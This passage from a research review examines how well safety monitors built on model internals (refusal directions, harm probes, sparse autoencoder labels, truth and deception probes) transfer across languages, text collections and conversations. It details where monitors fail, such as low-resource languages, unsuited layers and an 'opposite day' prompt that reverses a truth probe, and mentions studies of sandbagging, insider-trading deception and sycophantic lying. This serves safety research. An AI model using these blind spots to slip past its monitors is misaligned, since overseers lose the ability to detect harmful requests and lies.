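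The results are strong on both the angle test and the effect test, but the way Wang and colleagues chose the requests favours agreement between languages. Before computing a language's direction, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse in that language. The results are therefore weaker evidence about harmful requests that the model fails to recognise as something to refuse, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

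Without any intervention, the models' results differed greatly between languages. The table also gives silhouette scores, which measure how well harmful and harmless requests form two separate groups. For each request, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The request's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and a language's score is the average over its requests. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

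| Model | | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests complied with | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| | Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful requests complied with | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 74.0% |
| | Silhouette score | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful requests complied with | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
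| | Silhouette score | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Every model separated harmful requests from harmless ones best in English. Wang and colleagues argue that weak separation in other languages is a key reason why models comply with harmful requests in those languages. In their plots, the harmful requests that the models complied with lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones that the models refused. Moving the activations for these requests towards the refused group made the models refuse nearly all of them.

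The silhouette scores support this argument less well. In Llama, German scored much lower than English but had almost the same refusal rate. Yoruba scored higher than German, even though the model refused only about one in six harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that lies too close to the harmless ones. If so, the score combines how compact the groups are with how far apart they are, and only the distance between them matters for refusal.

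### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. On a 0-to-5 scale of language resources, Belarusian is in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1. Ivanova repeated the earlier procedure on the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

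Such high starting rates make the effect of removing a direction hard to judge. After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, for example, the model complied with 92% of the harmful Tajik requests. That looks like successful transfer until one remembers that the rate was 92% to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculated a corrected effect:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Since 1 − c is the share it refused, Δ is the fraction of the original refusals that disappeared. A Δ of 1 means every refusal depended on the direction, 0 means no net effect, and a negative value means refusals increased.

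| Source of the removed direction | Δ in English | Δ in Belarusian | Δ in Bashkir | Δ in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Removing the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reduce refusals even in their own languages. Refusals of Tajik requests showed no net change, and refusals of Bashkir requests rose from 12% to 28%. The corrected values for these two languages are noisy because the model refused few requests to begin with. In Tajik it refused only about 46 of the 572 requests, so a change of five requests moves Δ by 0.1.

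Ivanova's conclusion that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably affect refusal in any language fits the Bashkir direction but is too strong for the Tajik one, which accounted for 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The English direction accounted for most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. So when the model does refuse in these languages, it seems to use much the same direction as in English, but trying to find that direction from Bashkir or Tajik requests fails.

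Part of the problem may be the choice of layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01. The two were more similar at around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction matched the English one best at layers 20 to 25. A monitor that reads only one layer, chosen because it works in English, could miss a signal that is stronger at another layer.

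Adding the English direction did restore some refusals. The share of harmful requests with which the model complied fell from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The silhouette scores followed a similar order:

| Language | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 |

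All of these results come from one model, and machine translation may have weakened some requests. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. If a translation is garbled, the model may comply because it does not understand that the request is harmful.

### The right direction and the wrong side

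A direction can be the same in two languages even though a monitor built on it works in only one. In the earlier example, harmless English requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, measured in standard deviations, and the alarm is set at 2. If the line from the harmless average to the harmful average points the same way in a second language, the cosine between the two directions is exactly 1. The monitor can still fail in two ways.

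| | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUC | Harmful requests missed at the old threshold | Missed after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All scores shifted down | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Harmful scores less distinct | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 69% | 23% |

If all scores shift, setting a new threshold halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests fixes the monitor. No threshold recovers the accuracy lost when harmful requests move less far along the direction. Cosines don't show which of these problems a monitor has, or whether it works.

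Both kinds of change occur in real models. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.90 at layer 11, but the English direction was longer (37.4, against 22 to 25 for the others). The distance between harmful and harmless requests in the Indian languages was therefore only about 60 to 67% of the distance in English, and harm probes were about 7 percentage points less accurate in those languages. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (a cosine of at most 0.10), so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

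In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, using translations that native speakers had corrected. In Llama, they found a shift: Swahili requests had negative scores on the English refusal direction, which by themselves would suggest harmless requests. But the difference between harmful and harmless Swahili requests still pointed partly the same way as in English, with a cosine of 0.46.

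That was the best result in the study. Oppong and colleagues calculated how much of the English direction each language retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

where r is the refusal direction computed from requests in that language. This counts both the angle and the length of the new direction. Swahili in Llama retained 27%, but every other combination of language and model in their main results retained less than 10%, and several had negative values. Swahili itself was negative in Mistral and Qwen2.5.

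These near-zero values seem to contradict the parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found. The two studies used different languages and selected requests differently. Wang and colleagues kept only the harmful requests each model tended to refuse, whereas Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter. If a model does not recognise most harmful requests in Hausa as harmful, including them all would pull the average difference away from the English direction.

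A low silhouette score, however, does not prove that a probe would fail. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the centres of the two groups are a distance D apart. Two requests are then typically √200, or about 14.1, apart if they come from the same group, and √(200 + D²) apart if they come from different groups. Bashkir's score of 0.046 corresponds to D = 4.4, which would give a probe along the line joining the centres an AUC of 0.999. The score is low because it includes all the other ways in which requests differ, which don't affect the probe. English's score of 0.356 corresponds to D = 16.8, so the comparison still suggests that the groups are almost four times closer together in Bashkir, but only running a monitor can show whether it works.

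### English harm probes in other languages

Two groups tested this in 2026 and disagree about the result. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested 23 languages in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 79% in medium-resource ones and 44% in low-resource ones. Yet a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. Resetting the decision threshold with a few examples from the target language restored much of the lost refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto take this to mean that the models represent the harm but do not act on it.

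Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the harmless requests in that test were too easy. If harmful requests are about weapons and harmless ones are about recipes, a probe can separate them by subject or style. They trained probes in English on Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B and applied them to nine other languages. One test used harmful and harmless requests from unrelated datasets. The other used XSTest, whose harmless requests, like the question about killing a Python process, resemble harmful ones.

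| Language | Qwen2.5, easy test | Qwen2.5, hard test | Aya Expanse, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

These figures are AUCs, so in Qwen the English probe ranked 0.3% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order in English, 21% in Swahili and 44% in Amharic. Even with the best threshold, the probe would make many errors in Swahili and Amharic. On the easy test, it looked reliable enough to monitor all of these languages.

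Poor translation is the most obvious alternative explanation. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same (about 68 out of 100), but AUC fell between the easy test and the hard one by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. A language's resource level still predicted the fall after they controlled for translation quality.

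This check may miss the errors that matter most on the hard test. It compares strings of characters, and a translation can match the original almost everywhere but lose the one word that makes a request harmless. If the translated verb for ending a Python process means only "murder", the request is now strange and possibly threatening, and the probe is partly right to flag it. The two tests also use different harmful requests, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole difference. Requests written by native speakers would be a better test than machine translations.

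How models split words into tokens may also contribute. Qwen uses about 8 tokens per English word for Telugu and 5 for Amharic, and longer sequences might weaken the signal at the last token, where the probe reads it. But Hindi also takes about 5, and its AUC fell by only 0.07. With nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

The two results are compatible. If a direction mainly captures the subject of a request, it would give the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues measured, and resetting the threshold would recover many refusals of obviously harmful requests. It could still fail on harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a low-resource language, "dangerous subject" may therefore be a more accurate label than "harmful request".

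*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) trained the probe in more languages, using 6,000 examples in each of ten, including Georgian, Swahili, Tamil, Yoruba and Zulu. On its multilingual test, the average AUC over four model families fell by 0.006. AUC rose by 0.033 for Mistral and fell for the other three. English-only training was therefore not the main limitation on that test, although another kind of probe or other training data might do better.

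### Truth probes

Truth probes have done better, though mostly in an easier setting. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trained probes on English or Hindi to detect false answers, then tested them on Hinglish, which mixes the two languages. Their AUCs ranged from 0.876 to 0.991, meaning they ranked a true and a false answer in the wrong order about 1% to 12% of the time. In 10 of 12 comparisons, their AUC was within 0.05 of the best probe trained on Hinglish.

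The Hindi probes transferred better than the English ones in all six combinations of model and token position. English is therefore not necessarily the best training language for every monitor, even if the shared space favours it. Hinglish is a favourable case, though, because each probe had already been trained on one of the two languages it mixes. For low-resource languages, Balani and Panda cite a 2026 study by Datta and colleagues, in which the accuracy of hallucination detectors fell far less than the models' accuracy on the tasks themselves. The loss from switching languages therefore seems to depend on the concept as well as on how much text the model was trained on in that language.

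## Does a label written on one kind of text hold on another?

A label can also fail when the model and the language stay the same and only the kind of text changes. Labels come from the passages that activate a feature most, and those passages come from a particular collection, such as web pages, novels or chats. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a label can depend heavily on which collection is used.

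### One neuron, several concepts

BERT is an early language model from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron, so a neuron is a direction along one axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

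On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates, including one about the announcement of plans for a new Everton stadium. In the novels, the top sentences were about characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have written a confident label, but the label would have depended on the collection.

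To find out how common this is, the group showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

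The top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, though the samples were small, with 25 to 33 sets of each kind. Since there is no reason to expect a random direction to match a concept, a clear pattern in ten top examples is very weak evidence that a direction represents that pattern.

### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and the four collections occupy mostly separate regions, since a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which collection it came from. Within each collection, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one small neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. The neighbourhood at the edge is different for each collection.

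The group distinguishes this local structure from global concepts, which become more common along a direction everywhere in the space. Some concepts fall in between and follow a direction only within one collection. To look for both kinds, they sorted each collection into five equal bins by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from bin to bin. Five counts in random order would show such a trend 1.7% of the time (2/5!). Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four collections. If the trends were independent across collections, multiplying the four rates would give 0.5%, so BERT does seem to have some global directions, but most of the trends depend on the collection.

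Top examples are also often unusual sentences. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found patterns in 56% of the directions, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

### How top examples mislead

A label can fit every top passage and still be wrong. Suppose a latent's score gains 6 if the text contains a measured quantity and 3 if it contains an instruction, and the latent fires when the total is above 5. A researcher labels it using passages from a cookbook.

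| Sentence | Source | Score | Fires? | A cooking instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 g of flour. | Cookbook | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| The bag holds 1 kg of flour. | Cookbook | 6 | Yes | No |
| Stir until smooth. | Cookbook | 3 | No | Yes |
| Give 200 mg of ibuprofen. | Hospital notes | 9 | Yes | No |

The ten cookbook sentences that activate the latent most strongly all look like the first row, so the researcher labels it "cooking instruction". The researcher would find sentences like the second row by checking weaker activations, and sentences like the third by checking where the latent is off. But a researcher who did both might still settle on "amount of an ingredient", and would need text from outside the cookbook to correct that label.

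### Testing automatic labels on new text

SAE latents should be less prone to this problem than BERT's neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that explanations written by a model predicted held-out activations much better for the latents. But testing on held-out examples doesn't show whether the explanations would hold on a new kind of text.

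Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested labels directly on new text. They trained an SAE on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents, so its latents describe whole passages instead of tokens inside a chat model. A small medical language model wrote each label from one collection of biomedical literature, then used the label to predict whether the latent would fire on other texts. The average correlation between prediction and firing was 0.44 on the original collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others.

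The labels therefore lost a good part of their predictive value, but not all of it. Similarity of genre did not determine how much they lost. Labels did slightly better on a bioinformatics collection built from web questions and Wikipedia (0.29) than on a nutrition collection built mostly from research papers (0.26). The low starting score may partly reflect a weak predictor. When five doctors made the predictions, their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, but that test used latents with some of the highest scores.

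An example from Bouchacourt and Brison shows how a label can be too narrow. A latent labelled "pandemic impact" fired on the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" The latent probably responds to the impact of health problems in general, but the passages that happened to activate it most were about a pandemic.

A latent can also stay off when the text contains what its label describes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how often this happens in Gemma 3 27B, using latents that had labels about content and fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. These latents failed to fire on rewordings of the English sentence 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53, and on Serbian translations 21% of the time at layer 16 and 30% at layer 53.

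Serbian has two alphabets, so a text can be made to look different without changing any words. At layer 53, the latents missed 25.6% of cases in Latin letters and 34.6% in Cyrillic. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier. In a manual check, the labels were largely accurate for the passages that activated the latents most, but they did not indicate these gaps.

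Karne's figures could overstate or understate how often a monitor would miss a concept. They may be too high because they count only latents active at the last token of a sentence, where 10 to 20 fire at once. A latent that fired earlier in the reworded sentence counts as a miss, although a monitor that reads every token would have caught it. They may be too low because Karne chose latents that had already survived translation into Russian, and ordinary latents may be less reliable.

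Even small additions to a text can change which latents fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that putting adjectives in front of a phrase switched off about half of its active latents in the deeper layers of several models.

### Labels that were wrong from the start

A label that fails on new text may have been too narrow or too broad all along, in which case rewriting it fixes the problem. The dictionary may instead have no latent for the concept, so that the label belongs to the nearest substitute. That problem calls for a better dictionary. The latent may also respond to different things in different contexts, in which case it needs a separate label for each kind of text.

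Bad labels are easy to find. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. One latent had a label about web development, but it responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written to match the label did not activate it at all. Another was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling bad labels from bad latents. It shows a person the activating passages next to labels from several language models. The labels are at fault if they leave out a topic or word ending that the passages share, and the latent is at fault if the passages have nothing in common. The tool treats agreement between models as a sign that a label is reliable, but models given passages from the same cookbook could easily all produce the label "cooking instruction", even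 if it doesn't fit the latent on other text.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found more bad labels while comparing probes. A latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, so labelling the latent "AI-written text" because of its score would fail on another dataset.

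### SAE probes on shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on data that differed from their training data. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and SAE probes on the latents that differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes generally did better than the SAE probes on the eight shifted test sets, which included harder versions of grammar and logic tasks, translations, and questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

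An SAE probe might fail because it relies on irrelevant latents, and labels should make those easy to spot. The researchers had a language model rank eight latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the probes' losses on the shifted data, so most of the loss had to come from the relevant latents.

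The clearest case was a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. It did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any of 15 translations.

For a latent that is either on or off, there is a simple way to read these numbers. Suppose it fires on a share s of positives and a share f of negatives. A random positive outranks a random negative if only the positive fires, and the two tie if both or neither do. Counting ties as half gives

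AUC = s(1 − f) + ½[sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)] = (1 + s − f)/2

An AUC of 0.99 means that the share of positives on which the latent fires (s) is 98 percentage points higher than the share of negatives on which it fires (f). An AUC of 0.64 means a gap of only 28 points, so even if the latent never fired on negatives, it would miss 72% of positives. Moving the threshold cannot recover positives on which the latent is at zero.

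The correct label may be "mentions of living rooms in English". If another latent fires on the French phrase, rewriting the label and adding that latent to the monitor would be enough. If none does, the dictionary has no latent for living rooms in French.

### Dictionaries that lack the concept

The best evidence that a dictionary can lack a concept comes from the refusal experiments in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. The dictionary trained on web text had no clean latent for the end of a harmful request, while the one trained on chats did. The web-text dictionary's second most important latent for telling harmful requests from harmless ones fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. Someone labeling this latent by how well it separates the two groups might call it "harmful request", which would be wrong for a chemistry textbook.

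Removing the direction of the chat-data latent closest to the refusal direction reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the closest web-text latent's direction reduced them less. But the chat dictionary explained only 74% of the variance on web text, against 81% for the web-text dictionary. Training on chats therefore shifts the gaps in coverage to other text, which matters to a developer who wants one dictionary for every kind of text.

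Dictionaries leave concepts out because they are rare. Training favors the latents that most reduce the error, averaged over all tokens. Suppose a latent for harmful requests would reduce the error by 5 each time it fired, but would fire on only 1 in 100,000 tokens of web text. Its average benefit would be 0.00005. A latent for a minor formatting pattern that reduces the error by 0.01 on 1 token in 100 has an average benefit of 0.0001, so the dictionary would include that one instead. If the latent for harmful requests would fire on 1 in 1,000 tokens of chat data, its average benefit there would be 0.005, or 50 times that of the formatting latent.

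Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap when they tried to detect harmful intent in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. No single latent could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar test data, but did distinctly worse on new types of jailbreak. Ordinary probes on the full activations were nearly perfect on both the similar data and the new jailbreaks.

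Further training the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The group also trained ordinary probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions, and these did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations. Since the two sets of probes differed only in their input, the reconstructions must have lost some information relevant to harmful intent, which better labels can't recover.

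### Answerable questions

Some concepts may be too broad for any one latent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that show whether a question can be answered. They searched dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets. These are the results at layer 31:

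| Dataset | Example of an unanswerable question | Latents chosen on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage does not contain the answer | Best about 80% accurate |
| IDK | Where was the arrest? (the text mentions only that there was one) | A few did well |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question paired with a passage that does not settle it | Poor |
| Equations | n × t, when only n and u are given | Several did well |
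| Celebrities | The age of a person with a made-up name | A few did well |

According to the abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the performance of latents on new datasets ranged from almost random to better than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe reached about 90% on SQuAD. It did well on equations and matched the best latents on IDK, but did badly on celebrities. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

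When the group searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent that was more than 80% accurate, but it was often not the one they had chosen using SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Choosing latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD mostly made transfer worse. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

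Heindrich and colleagues blame the search method and the tendency of SAEs to split complex concepts among several latents. The label may also be too broad. A latent chosen on SQuAD might mean "the passage lacks the answer", which has little to do with whether a celebrity exists. Or the dictionary may have no latent for answerability in general, or the model may have no such concept. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it gives little reason to think that any latent changed meaning between datasets.

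### Does a feature ever really change its meaning?

BERT's neurons are the strongest candidates for a real change of meaning, but even for them a broader label is hard to rule out. All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote for neuron 221 contain the name of a person, band or football club. This may be a coincidence, since names are common in all these collections, but the label "names" would cover the sentences about songs, dates and briefcases. The random directions are more convincing evidence of a change in meaning, because nobody would expect a single hidden concept behind them.

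There is little evidence on this question for SAE latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the possibility that automatic labels don't show how much a latent's firing depends on context. To show that a latent's meaning changed, researchers would have to label it separately on two collections of text. Each label would need to predict firing in its own collection but not in the other, and no broader label could predict firing in both. Bouchacourt and Brison wrote their labels using only one collection, so a drop in correlation from 0.44 to 0.23 could have any of the three causes.

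One test that came closer found a stable meaning. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that helps detect answers unsupported by their source documents. The latent's top examples in general pretraining text matched the meaning found on the detection task. GPT-5 also used the label to predict the latent's activation on 24 new cases from the task, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual activations. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.37 and 0.85. The researchers had also picked this latent because it was useful.

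## Do truth, deception and harm detectors hold in new topics, formats and long conversations?

Labeling a probe takes less guesswork than labeling an SAE latent, because researchers choose the concept first, such as "true statement" or "malicious request", and then collect examples with and without it. But the probe may still learn some other difference between the two sets. It can then misclassify new text, even if the model's weights never change.

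### Truth and the word "not"

Early truth probes, trained on statements like "The city of Bhopal is in India", failed on statements that contained "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B true and false statements on six topics, along with their negations, and approximated each activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

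Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

In affirmative statements, the step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained only on these learns t_G + t_P. In negated statements the step is 2(t_G − t_P), and the probe's score changes in proportion to

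(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If the two directions are equally long, the probe is no better than chance on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and its results fit this formula. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. In these early layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, with an AUC near 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and a probe trained on the same affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. A developer who tested only affirmative statements could easily pick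 a layer where the probe fails on negated ones, because accuracy on affirmative statements was nearly perfect from layer 4.

Bürger and colleagues trained a detector on data that included negated statements. It reached 94% accuracy on topics it had not seen, but only 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or". They also tested 52 role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent may or may not be hiding termites from a buyer. Their detector correctly classified 95% of the model's clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for an ordinary logistic regression probe. Slides for the paper, *Truth is Universal*, give 93.8%. Only 104 of the model's 208 replies were clear, though, and a deployed monitor would also have to handle the ambiguous ones.

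### Different tasks, different detectors

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, concluded that models represent truth in several separate ways. They collected answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models on ten datasets and trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The probes read the activation at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral's chat version, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUC of 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics.

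On other datasets, most probes still did better than chance, but they rarely beat a much simpler detector that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. They beat it mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

The transfer figures also overstate how well a detector would work as a monitor, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7. This makes sense when testing whether two tasks share a line in activation space, but a monitor with an AUC of 0.3 would tend to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct than right ones.

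Bürger and colleagues mostly tested whether a model can recognise a false statement that it reads, while Orgad and colleagues looked for internal signs that the model's own answer is wrong. A model can give a wrong answer without any such sign, so a good truth direction could still miss many errors.

### Can a general direction exist alongside narrow ones?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth directions for different tasks lie in perpendicular subspaces, and treats this as evidence against a universal truth direction. Ying and colleagues argue that task-specific directions don't rule out a general one, because a model can have both. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

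They also found a better way to compare two probes, w_A and w_B:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, so this is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Directions along which the activations hardly vary no longer count, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still give similar scores. This measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC between datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. But w_B is a probe trained on the new domain, so the measure can't predict how another probe will do there until someone has labelled data from that domain.

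A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. But a probe can do well in several domains that share no truth direction. For example, two domains could have perpendicular truth directions, with the centres of true and false statements 4 standard deviations apart along each. A probe halfway between the two directions is 45 degrees from both, so it separates the centres by 4 × cos 45° = 2.83 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.977 in each domain. In a third domain, with a truth direction perpendicular to the other two, its AUC would be 0.5.

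Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened it. They tested the joint probe only on new examples from the domains it was trained on, so its success there doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

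### Deception in different scenarios

Truth probes can also detect deception if the model represents its own lies as false. Ying and colleagues cite 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as evidence that such probes generalise to strategic deception. In Ying and colleagues' own tests, probes trained on the five kinds of truth transferred to most of the benchmarks from earlier work. These included insider trading, in which a model acting as a stock trader uses an illegal tip and hides it from its manager, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

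The same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie, and probes from earlier work failed on them too. One was sycophantic lying, which models seem to represent less like other falsehoods after chat training. The other came from telling the model to pretend to be dishonest. The dataset counts a true statement as the lie in this case because it violates the user's expectations.

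The labels are reversed on that second dataset, so a perfect detector of literal falsehood would have an AUC of 0 and a perfect detector of violated expectations would have an AUC of 1. An AUC near 0.5 means the probes detected neither reliably. Before using a detector labelled "lie", a developer has to decide which of the two it should detect.

### One conversation can reverse the scores

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a truth probe can go from right to wrong within a single conversation. They gave the chat version of Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and trained a probe on the activations at "Yes" or "No". For each set of questions, they calculated a margin by subtracting the other answer's score from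 the factual answer's score and summing the differences. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

The margin became negative after a short prompt told the model that today was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. An "ethics" direction flipped in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, so that it had to identify the factual answer with or without the prompt.

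They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its consciousness, and in the other it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
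|---|---|---|---|---|
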